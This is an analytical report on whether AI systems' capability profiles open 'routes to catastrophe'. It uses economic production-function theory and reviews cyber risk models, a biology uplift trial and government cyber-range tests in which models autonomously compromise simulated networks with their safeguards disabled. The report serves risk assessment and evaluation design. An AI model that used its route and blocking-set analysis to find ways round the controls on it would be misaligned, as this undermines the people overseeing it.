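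According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, AI is still weak at long tasks, unfamiliar puzzles, recognizing its own errors, and physical work. Some of the paper's evidence is already old. In one comparison published in 2025, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on research tasks with a two-hour limit, but people scored twice as high as AI when both had 32 hours. Models have since become much better at long tasks. The gap in physical work looks wider, with robots succeeding at only 12 percent of real household tasks in figures from 2026. That weakness would hold back an AI that had to do laboratory work by itself, but it offers no protection on routes that need only software or where people do the physical work.

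## Do many routes let strengths make up for weaknesses?

Having many routes can let an AI system's strengths make up for its weaknesses, even though no single route does. A system that is too weak in one capability for one route may be strong enough in others to take a different route. How much its strengths can compensate depends on which combinations of capabilities the available routes require. Economists have worked out much of the theory while studying how producers combine machines and workers.

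### Rigid techniques in a flexible economy

Some production methods don't allow one input to be substituted for another. If a delivery firm needs one driver for each van, a second van is useless without a second driver. Economists call such a method a *fixed-proportions* or *Leontief* technique. Yet an economy as a whole often seems able to replace workers with machines a little at a time.

In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed how both could be true. *Linearity, Geometry, and Substitution in Aggregate Production* (Chambers and Toda, 2023) summarises the result. The economy has a very large number of production units, each with a limited capacity and its own fixed proportions of inputs. If these proportions vary across the units in a suitable way, total output follows a *Cobb-Douglas* function, in which output is proportional to capital raised to one power times labour raised to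 another. The economy can then offset a small percentage cut in one input with a percentage increase in the other, although no single unit can.

Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, developed a version that is closer to the case of AI, because the producer uses only one technique at a time. With K units of capital and L units of labour, technique i produces

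min(b_i × K, a_i × L),

where b_i and a_i are the amounts of output that each unit of capital and labour can support. The scarcer input sets the limit. The producer then chooses the technique with the highest output, so the result is the maximum, across techniques, of these minimums.

This is the best-route score in different notation, with capital and labour replacing two capabilities and b_i replacing 1 divided by a route's minimum. Jones found that the choice among rigid techniques produces a Cobb-Douglas function if techniques that get more from capital get less from labour, at a constant percentage rate. The choice among routes must therefore also produce one if their minimums trade off in that way.

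### Deriving the trade-off

Suppose that only two capabilities matter and that an AI system has levels x and y in them. Suppose also that there is a route for every pair of positive minimums, s and t, for which

s^a × t^b = c,

where a, b and c are positive constants. The menu then includes routes that need a lot of the first capability and little of the second, routes that need the reverse, and everything in between.

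On any one route the score is the smaller of x/s and y/t. Call it m. Then x is at least m × s and y is at least m × t, so x^a × y^b is at least m^(a+b) × c. Rearranging this shows that no route can have a score above

(x^a × y^b ÷ c)^(1/(a+b)).

The route with s = x/limit and t = y/limit reaches this limit exactly. These values satisfy the condition for being on the menu, and both ratios, x/s and y/t, equal the limit. The formula is therefore the best-route score.

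In the simplest case, a and b are both 1 and c is 36. The menu then has every route with s × t = 36, and the score is the square root of xy/36. On a scale with no upper limit, systems with the profiles (9, 4), (6, 6) and (12, 3) all score 1. Each can take a route that the other two cannot.

The worse a weakness gets, the more strength it takes to make up for further losses. If the system at (6, 6) loses a point in the second capability, it needs 7.2 in the first, an increase of 1.2. If the system at (12, 3) loses a point in the second, it needs 18 in the first, an increase of 6. A system with none of the second capability can't make up for it with any amount of the first.

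The exponents determine how much of one capability makes up for a shortfall in the other. If a were 2 and b were 1, doubling the first capability would make up for having only a quarter as much of the second.

The formula is least believable for systems with the most uneven capabilities. *Inverse problems in models of resource distribution* (2017) points out that, in a model like Houthakker's, a Cobb-Douglas function requires techniques that need almost no inputs, which it calls a "horn of plenty". The menu here has a milder version of this problem. One route needs 360 in one capability and only 0.1 in the other, and it is hard to think of a real plan like that.

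### A short menu gives a staircase

If only three of the routes remain, with minimums of (4, 9), (6, 6) and (9, 4), the system at (12, 3) no longer has an open route, because every route needs at least 4 in the second capability. Its score falls from 1 to 0.75. A system at (8, 5) also has no open route, although it was well above the limit when all the routes were available. It has too little of the second capability for the routes at (4, 9) and (6, 6), and too little of the first for the one at (9, 4).

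The next table shows how much of the second capability a system needs for each level of the first.

| Level of first capability | Needed on the full menu | Needed on the short menu |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | no level is enough |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 |

The smooth curve is now a series of steps. Raising the first capability from 6 to 8 doesn't make up for any weakness in the second, but raising it from 8 to 9 makes up for two points. Someone who tested systems only on the flat part of a step would conclude that strengths never make up for weaknesses, while testing them on either side of an edge would lead to the opposite conclusion.

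More routes make the steps smaller. Each of the three routes needs 1.5 times as much of the first capability as the one before. If a system's levels are between 4 and 9 and it would only just qualify on the full menu, it may need up to 22 percent more of both capabilities to qualify with only these three routes. Ten evenly spaced routes would reduce this shortfall to less than 5 percent. With four capabilities instead of two, the same precision would take hundreds of routes, because there are many more combinations to cover.

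No published list is nearly that long, so if each entry were a single route, the trade-off would have large steps. But an entry such as "cyberattack" probably covers many variants, some of which need more technical skill and less planning than others. The steps could therefore be much smaller than the lists suggest.

### Does it matter that nobody knows the menu?

Economists don't have a complete list of techniques either, so Jones also worked out what happens when researchers discover them at random. Each technique's two productivities are independent draws from *Pareto distributions*, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. Expected output is then a Cobb-Douglas function again.

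Jones checked this with a simulation that relaxed some of the assumptions by allowing a little substitution within each technique and letting producers combine two techniques. It drew about 500 techniques at random, recorded the output for one amount of capital per worker, and repeated this a thousand times. The theory predicted that a 1 percent increase in capital per worker would raise output per worker by about 0.333 percent, and the simulation gave 0.325 percent. But capital explained only 73 percent of the variation in output (measured in logarithms), because some draws happened to include better techniques than others. The smooth curve describes the average over many possible sets of techniques, and the results for the set that actually exists may differ from it.

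In this model, the number of techniques doesn't affect the exponents, so adding techniques doesn't change the rate at which one input can replace the other. Doubling the number does raise expected output, by about 10 percent with the values in Jones's simulation. By analogy, discovering new routes of the same general kind would make every system more dangerous, but strengths would not make up for weaknesses any better on average.

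Even when there is only one route, a risk model with uncertain minimums can show a smooth trade-off between capabilities that no actual system could use. Suppose analysts know only that the route's two minimums are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. They would give a system at (9, 4) a 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent chance of having the route open, and a system at (6, 6) a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent chance, so the first system's strength seems to make up for its weakness. If the analysts then learn that the minimums are (5, 5), the route is open to the system at (6, 6) but not to the one at (9, 4), and no further increase in the latter's stronger capability would open it.

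### Routes that are hard in every way

Jones's result depends on the two productivities being independent. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, dropped that assumption and found that substitution could range from none to complete.

The example with uncertain minimums shows why. Each minimum is still equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, but the two can now be related. They might always be equal, so a route that is hard in one respect is just as hard in the other, or they might always add up to 10, so a route that is hard in one respect is easy in the other. The table gives the chance that a route drawn this way is open to each system.

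| How the two minimums are related | What the chance depends on | System at (9, 4) | System at (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | the weaker capability | 40% | 60% |
| Unrelated | the product of the two levels | 36% | 36% |
| Always add up to 10 | the sum of the two levels | 30% | 20% |

When each route's two minimums are equal, a system at (9, 4) gains nothing from having 9 rather than 4 in the first capability, because any route that needs 4 or less in the second also needs 4 or less in the first. When each route's two minimums add up to 10, a point of one capability is as useful as a point of the other, provided that the system's levels add up to at least 10.

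Growiec measured this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their exchange rate changes by 1 percent. It is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 for a Cobb-Douglas function and infinite for perfect substitutes. For rigid techniques with equally spread productivities, Growiec found that

elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 + αδ),

where α describes how spread out the productivities are (a higher α means fewer extreme values) and δ describes how they are related. If δ is 0, they are independent and the elasticity is 1, as in Jones's model. With α at 5, a δ of 0.5 lowers the elasticity to 0.29, and a δ of −0.1 raises it to 2. A positive δ means that techniques that need little capital also tend to need little labour, so there is less to gain by switching.

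Growiec had no evidence on how the productivities of real techniques are related, and nobody has such evidence for routes to catastrophe. There is some reason to expect that routes needing more of one capability also need more of the others. Conquering the world would probably take more planning, more persuasion and more technical skill than killing ten million people. If routes differ mainly in ambition, the least ambitious ones need less of every capability, which makes the others redundant, like the invented Route 4.

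A long list of routes can contain few useful alternatives, even when their requirements are unrelated. If a hundred routes each have random, unrelated minimums for two capabilities, an average of only about five are not redundant. With four capabilities, the average is about 28. Even fewer remain if routes that need more of one capability also tend to need more of the others.

### Why an average score can't replace the menu

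Even if strengths can make up for weaknesses, a weighted sum of a system's capabilities can't always show whether the system is dangerous. No choice of weights and danger threshold works for the invented three-route menu (cyber 8 and planning 6; biology 8 and persuasion 5; persuasion 8 and planning 7).

A system with the profile (9, 3, 2, 6) in cyber, biology, persuasion and planning opens Route 1, and one with (2, 9, 6, 3) opens Route 2. A system halfway between them has the profile (5.5, 6, 4, 4.5). It scores 0.69, 0.75 and 0.50 on the three routes, so every route is closed.

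No weighted sum can give that result. Whatever the weights, the middle system's total is the average of the other two totals. So if a weighted sum correctly puts the two uneven systems above the danger threshold, it must also put the harmless middle system above it.

The same problem arises on any finite menu of routes, as long as at least two are not redundant. There are always two dangerous profiles with a safe one halfway between them, so an overall capability index can't show which systems have an open route, whatever its weights.

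A weighted sum also fails for the full menu of routes with s × t = 36, but for a different reason. The systems at (6, 6), (9, 4) and (12, 3) are equally dangerous, yet their levels add up to 12, 13 and 15. A system at (15, 0) also totals 15 but has no open route. Here a mixture of two systems is more dangerous than either one, since the system halfway between (9, 4) and (4, 9) has the profile (6.5, 6.5) and a score of 1.08.

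Adding up the levels would work for one kind of menu, which has a route for every pair of minimums that add up to 12. The best-route score would then be (x + y)/12, a plain average apart from the scale. Growiec reached the same extreme in the economic model, where capital and labour become perfect substitutes when the relationship between their productivities is sufficiently negative. But such a menu must include the routes (12, 0) and (0, 12), each of which needs only one capability. If every route to catastrophe needs several capabilities, strengths can't make up for weaknesses as freely as they do in an average.

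### Two half-finished plans

The comparison with economics fails when producers use several techniques at once. A firm can divide its workers and machines between two factories and add up what they make. Chambers and Toda show that if doubling a technique's inputs doubles its output, a firm with the average of two sets of inputs can, by mixing techniques, produce at least the average of the two outputs.

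Suppose the three invented routes were factory techniques and the capability levels were stocks of materials. With the halfway profile, the factory could simultaneously run the first technique at 69 percent of full scale and the second at 75 percent, since they use different materials. It would produce 1.44 units in total, although neither technique could produce one unit by itself.

An AI system with the same profile would have two plans it couldn't complete. Being 69 percent of the way to meeting one route's requirements and 75 percent of the way to meeting another's doesn't add up to a route it can complete. Unlike materials, capabilities don't run out with use. A system with a cyber capability of 9 can apply all of it to every plan it attempts, so it doesn't need to divide its skill between routes and wouldn't gain anything by doing so.

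Houthakker's derivation depends on adding outputs together, so it is a looser guide to AI risk than Jones's main derivation, which allows only one technique at a time and so doesn't need to add outputs.

Partial routes might sometimes add up in practice, as in Barak's "hot mess". Whether they do depends on the kind of harm. Deaths can accumulate across several smaller disasters, but an attempt to take control of a government usually either succeeds or fails.

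### How schoolchildren subtract fractions

Educational researchers have fitted models with this structure to real data. Pupils can often solve a problem in more than one way, and each way needs its own set of skills. De la Torre and Douglas (2008), in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, analysed 2,144 middle school pupils' answers to 15 fraction subtraction problems.

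One of the problems was 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. A pupil can borrow one from the 4, making the first number 3 16/12, and then subtract the whole numbers and the fractions separately. Or the pupil can convert both numbers to improper fractions and work out 52/12 − 31/12. Borrowing needs four skills and converting needs three. Both need basic fraction subtraction and simplifying the answer.

For each method, the model first checks whether the pupil has every skill required. If at least one method is available, it treats the pupil as able to solve the problem. A menu of routes combines AND and OR in the same way, except that here a pupil either has a skill or lacks it. The model then allows for the chance that an able pupil may slip, or that a pupil without the necessary skills may guess correctly.

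Across the whole test, each strategy used five of seven skills, and the two had three skills in common. De la Torre and Douglas compared the two-strategy model with one that allowed only the borrowing strategy. The one-strategy model did better on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity, by a margin they considered strong evidence. Allowing a second strategy clearly helped with only one problem, 2 − 1/3, where the estimated chance of guessing correctly fell from 17 to 6 percent. This suggests that some apparent guesses came from pupils using the other method, though the researchers may instead have listed a skill the problem didn't need.

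The pupils had an alternative strategy, but it explained little about who got the answers right. This may be partly because the two strategies shared three skills, so a pupil who lacked one of them often couldn't switch. The result comes from one test with only two strategies, so it doesn't show that alternatives are unimportant in general.

The study also simulated pupils who could use two strategies. The single-strategy model overestimated the chance of guessing on many problems, because it counted successes with the other strategy as lucky guesses. People testing AI could similarly mistake a success for a fluke if the system lacks a skill they thought was essential but has found another way.

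The two-strategy model assumes that pupils will find a method that suits them and that both methods are equally hard to carry out. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021) also point out, in *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research*, that the model can't estimate how likely pupils are to use each method. Their alternative gives each pupil one preferred method and each method its own rates of slipping and guessing. A pupil may then fail by preferring the wrong method when the other would have worked. An AI system could have the same problem. Strength in one area makes up for weakness in another only if the system, or the person using it, recognises which route fits the system's strengths.

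### Testing whether skills can replace each other

The same kind of statistics can test whether skills make up for each other within a single task. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 fairly small open models from three families on 1,040 planning problems, and compared two types of formula for predicting which problems each model would solve. The compensatory type adds up a model's abilities and converts the total into a chance of success. The non-compensatory type calculates a separate chance for each ability and multiplies them, so one low chance brings down the result.

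A non-compensatory formula with two abilities gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. Adding a second ability to the compensatory formula hardly improved its predictions. The two abilities in the non-compensatory formula were working out what a single action would do and working out which situations were reachable. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but did little for the second.

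These results support assuming that strengths can't make up for weaknesses within a single route, at least when its requirements resemble those of the planning problems. They also suggest that "planning" may be too broad to count as one capability. A model that is good at planning on average might still fall short on a route that needs both abilities.

Choosing the wrong type of formula can distort the measurements of skills. According to *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026), earlier research found that a compensatory model significantly underestimated skills when fitted to answers generated from a non-compensatory one. If an AI system fails a test because of one weakness, and the analysis then lowers the estimates of its other skills, evaluators may miss a strength that opens a different route to catastrophe.

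### When can a strength make up for a weakness?

A strength can make up for a weakness only if some route uses the strength and requires no more of the weaker capability than is available. One capability can therefore make up for another at some levels but not at others. If the only routes require levels (4, 9), (6, 6) and (9, 4) of two capabilities, a level of 9 in the first can make up for having only 4 in the second, but no level of the first can make up for having 3, because every route requires at least 4 in the second.

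The number of routes matters because it determines the size of the steps. On the three-route menu of cyber, biology, persuasion and planning, the steps are very large. A system with the profile (8, 3, 2, 6) just qualifies for Route 1. If it loses one point of cyber skill, other strengths can make up for the loss, but this takes at least seven more points, six in persuasion and one in planning, which together open Route 3.

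The variety of the routes' requirements matters at least as much as their number. A hundred routes that all need (6, 6) allow no more substitution than one. If all the routes lie between (5, 7.2) and (7.2, 5), a system with less than 5 in either capability has no open route, however closely the routes are spaced. A very uneven system benefits from a route at the far end of the range, with a high minimum for its stronger capability and a low minimum for its weaker one.

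Strengths can make up for weaknesses only if the system also meets any minimum that applies to every route. If every route with s × t = 36 also needed planning 6, the first two capabilities could still make up for each other, but a system with planning 5 would have no open route even if it had 100 in both. Even if some routes needed planning 7 or 9 instead, no strength could make up for having less than 6.

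For an AI system acting alone, specialised capabilities are probably the easiest to replace. Cyberattacks and engineered disease are separate routes that need different technical skills, so strength in one field could make up for weakness in the other. Long-horizon planning and reliability are harder to replace, because most of the routes open to such a system seem to need both.

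## What do tests and risk models of real AI systems show?

How far an AI system's strengths make up for its weaknesses depends on two things researchers can test: whether a system that gets better at single steps also completes more whole routes, and whether different routes depend on different capabilities. If the same few capabilities determine success on every route, a system that fails on one route will probably fail on the others too, however many there are.

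The most relevant evidence comes from risk models of cyberattacks, a laboratory trial with novices, and tests in which AI systems try to break into simulated company networks. None of it covers a complete route to catastrophe. The cyber models measure harm in dollars, and the laboratory and network tests use safe stand-ins for parts of a route.

### Multiplying the steps of a cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks by people who use AI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Most of the work took place at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model multiplies four quantities:

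expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attempt succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so the chance of success is also a product,

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁),

where each term after the first is the chance that a step succeeds given that the previous one did. Estimating the steps this way partly allows for the fact that they tend to succeed or fail together.

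When a step contains alternatives, Murray and colleagues distinguish those an attacker can try one after another (OR) from those where the attacker must pick one (CHOICE). If two independent alternatives each have a 50 percent chance of success, an attacker who can try both succeeds 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one who must choose. The same distinction applies to whole routes to catastrophe, because an AI system with two open routes gets two chances only if it can still try the second after failing at the first.

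Multiplying the steps' chances of success also shows why help with most of the steps may achieve little. If four steps of an attack each have a 90 percent chance of success and a fifth has a 10 percent chance, the whole attack works 6.6 percent of the time. AI that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to 10 percent, while AI that only raised the hard step's chance to 50 percent would raise it to 33 percent.

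No data connect an AI system's test scores with the success of real attacks, so Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgement. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated how much AI would help with one type of attack, ransomware against small businesses, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, and the other eight risk models would have required thousands more. For those, Murray and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

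They combined the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws a random value for each quantity from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Each draw used only one expert's estimates, so one expert's pessimistic estimates were never mixed with another's optimistic ones.

With the AI systems of 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It rose further when the experts imagined AI that could reliably complete every task in the tests. The size of the increase depended heavily on who made the estimates. For ransomware against small businesses, the human experts expected larger increases than the simulated experts did, with differences of more than a factor of ten. The two groups nearly agreed on the chances of success, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities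 such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply, so if three quantities are each 70 percent too low, their product is 97 percent too low.

The estimated risk was lower with AI than without it for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their estimates also had narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the average, so the lower risk may come partly from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI systems have also become far better at cyberattacks since the study.

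### Better at most steps but no better overall

A laboratory trial gives more direct evidence about whether help with single steps lets people complete a whole process. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

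| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the full core set. Chance could explain all of these differences, though the gain in cell culture was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on all except finishing the cloning task.

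Cloning seems to have been a bottleneck. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner but were about as likely as the others to order the right ones, because the AI models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. This fits the rule for a single route, since being better at cell culture can't make up for failing at cloning.

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core set, too few to confirm that explanation. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing it, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest loss) to 2.62 (a substantial gain).

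The results also suggest that the abilities are correlated. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start virus production, so anyone who managed both cloning and virus production had done all three core tasks. If success at cloning and success at virus production were unrelated, about 3 percent of regular attenders in the internet group and 4 percent in the AI group would have completed all three. The actual figures were 8 and 6 percent.

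Written tests of the same generation of AI had given a very different impression. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, yet both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do the work may teach hands-on skills better than text does, and that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

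Even a high completion rate would not have shown that the participants could follow a whole route, because they never combined the tasks into one project and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. The trial also offered no alternative to the core set, so someone who was good at everything except cloning had no other way to succeed.

### Finishing a simulated cyberattack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to testing a whole route by building *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where an AI system has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The system starts with access to the network, and no security team tries to stop it.

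In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

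The average number of steps a model completes poorly predicts how often it completes the whole range. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, that average would determine how often it did so. The table compares the completion rates predicted this way with the actual results.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Predicted completions in 10 attempts | Actual completions |
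|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |

All three models finished less often than predicted. Ten attempts is a small sample, and some attempts may have stopped because AISI limits how much text a model can process in each one. But the results are consistent with a few of the later steps being much harder than the rest. On such a route, a model can complete half of the route and still have much less than an even chance of finishing it.

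Models also became good at separate tasks before they could reliably combine them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six single tasks that would each take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview succeeded at all six every time. Yet a newer version finished The Last Ones in only 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how hard a range is.

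The security company Irregular describes the same weakness in *CyScenarioBench*, where models commonly did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. In a later post, *Introducing SOLVE+*, the company writes that models can now chain single tasks into full operations.

AISI's newest results support this. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. GPT-6.2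 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

In less than eight months, the best result went from 3 completions in 10 attempts on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a better defended one. For this kind of task, progress on single steps did eventually lead to completed attacks. However, Zero Energy still had no security team watching, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9 notes that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Breaking into a company's network is also only one part of any route to catastrophe.

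The models succeeded on Zero Energy through weaknesses that AISI had not deliberately built into it. Even the builders of this small artificial network did not have a full list of the ways through it, which makes it harder to trust that anyone's list of routes to catastrophe is complete.

### Do different routes need different strengths?

Murray and colleagues found that the main driver of the increase in risk varied by scenario. In some scenarios it was the number of attackers, and in others it was the chance of success or the damage from each attack. It was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI also did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

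AI could also raise the total risk without making an attack more likely to succeed. In the models, the chance of success for data theft didn't rise, but the total risk did because there were more attacks. For ransomware against large companies, the chance of success rose while the estimated total risk fell. A list of the capabilities each attack needs wouldn't show the increase for data theft, because it doesn't include how many people try.

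These differences can't establish that a menu contains routes suited to different AI systems, because all nine models measure AI capability with the same two sets of cybersecurity tasks. Neither set measures persuasion, which phishing depends on. A very persuasive AI that was poor at technical work would therefore look weak in every scenario, including the one that suited it best.

The method also barely accounts for uneven capabilities within cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to assume that an AI able to do a given task could do all the easier ones. They acknowledge that real models may pass the tasks in a different order. The variation among the nine scenarios therefore comes from the experts' judgements about attacks, not from comparing AI systems with different strengths.

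The cyber ranges cover different systems, and results so far suggest that similar capabilities decide whether attacks on them succeed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models that anyone can download with models that only their developers control, reports results on The Last Ones that were broadly consistent with those on the other ranges. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so it failed at a requirement shared by two routes with different targets.

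GLM-5.2, one of the downloadable models in the comparison, matched Opus 4.6 on single tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. This matters because weak planning would probably block more routes to catastrophe for an AI acting alone than a missing technical skill would.

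Kimi K3's results show how a weakness in one test can give false reassurance. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the model 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, and it reached the most serious level in none of them, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones, a network attack range, in one of its attempts. The range evidently didn't require exploitation skill at that level, so anyone who considered the skill essential for attacking a network would have wrongly expected the model to fail every time.

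Comparing two strong models is harder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of expert-level single tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. But in AISI's later tests, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. With ten attempts each, a gap of that size could easily be luck, though the models may also have different strengths.

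### The missing test

Even a perfect test of one route can't show whether strength on some routes makes up for weakness on others. Suppose researchers test three AI systems on Route 1, and A succeeds in 90 percent of attempts while B and C always fail. The table gives two of the many possible sets of full results, listing each system's success rates on Routes 1, 2 and 3 in order.

| System | If general ability decides | If each route needs different strengths |
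|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 90% | 90%, 0%, 0% |
| B | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 90%, 0% |
| C | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 90% |

The results for Route 1 are the same in both cases. But in the first case only A can complete any route, while in the second each of the three systems can complete at least one. Researchers can detect this difference only by testing the same systems on several complete routes.

No published study appears to have done this. The factor analyses of benchmarks cover many systems but compare scores on separate tests, not completed routes, and developers' safety thresholds mostly treat each danger separately. Jackson and colleagues write that researchers have few methods for comparing catastrophe scenarios systematically. They describe a framework for examining how each capability could become a bottleneck and how capabilities interact. It produces broad bands of risk based on assessors'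 judgements, so it could help in choosing what to test but can't replace test results.

A useful test would need systems with similar overall ability but different strengths. If one system were better at everything, it would probably do best on every route. Researchers would measure each capability separately, then use the best-route score to predict which systems would complete which routes. If an average of the capabilities predicted the results just as well, the separate scores would add little. The researchers could also let each system choose its route, to check whether it recognises the one that suits it.

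Such a test would also need far more than ten attempts per system. Researchers would need about 42 attempts with each system to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 30 percent of the time from one that succeeds 60 percent of the time. Testing five systems on three routes would take 630 attempts. AISI put the cost of one long attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 630 would cost about $54,000.

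That is practical for simulated networks, but three cyber ranges would cover only a small part of the possible routes and might all depend on the same skills. Routes that involve laboratory work are much harder to include. The biology trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time to compare two groups on one set of tasks, and it was still too small to give a clear answer.

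## What would it take to close every route?

An AI system has an open route if it meets every requirement on at least one route, so closing every route means that it falls short of at least one requirement on each. This follows from De Morgan's law in logic, by which negating a statement swaps AND and OR and negates each part. For example, the opposite of "(A and B) or (C and D)" is "(not A or not B) and (not C or not D)".

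A single route is easy to close because it needs several capabilities, and a shortfall in any one of them blocks it. Closing every route is hard, since one overlooked route can still lead to catastrophe. Suppose a hundred routes each have their own safeguard, and each safeguard has a 99 percent chance of working. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all hundred work is only about 37 percent.

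### Finding the smallest blocking sets

On the invented menu, Route 1 needs cyber and planning, Route 2 needs biology and persuasion, and Route 3 needs persuasion and planning. A system has no open route if it has

(no cyber or no planning) and (no biology or no persuasion) and (no persuasion or no planning),

where "no" means less than the route's minimum. Picking one item from each bracket gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to close the menu, but several include more than they need to. Blocking cyber, biology and persuasion works, for example, but so does blocking only cyber and persuasion. Without the repeats and the unnecessary items, three blocking sets are left:

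- planning and persuasion
- planning and biology
- cyber and persuasion

Lacking any one capability would not close every route to a system, because no capability is needed for all three. Lacking two may not be enough either. For example, a system without cyber or biology capabilities, which may be the two that would worry people most, could still take Route 3. For the next table, we assume that a system has a 50% chance of having enough of each capability, independently of the others.

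| Capabilities blocked | Routes left | Chance of an open route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 and 3 | 50% |
| Cyber | 2 and 3 | 37.5% |
| Biology | 1 and 3 | 37.5% |
| Planning | 2 | 25% |
| Persuasion | 1 | 25% |
| Cyber and biology | 3 | 25% |
| Any of the three blocking sets | none | 0% |

Blocking both cyber and biology achieves no more than blocking planning alone. With more routes, the difference could be much larger. If no two of a hundred routes shared a capability, closing them all would require blocking at least a hundred capabilities, whereas if all of them shared one, blocking that one would be enough.

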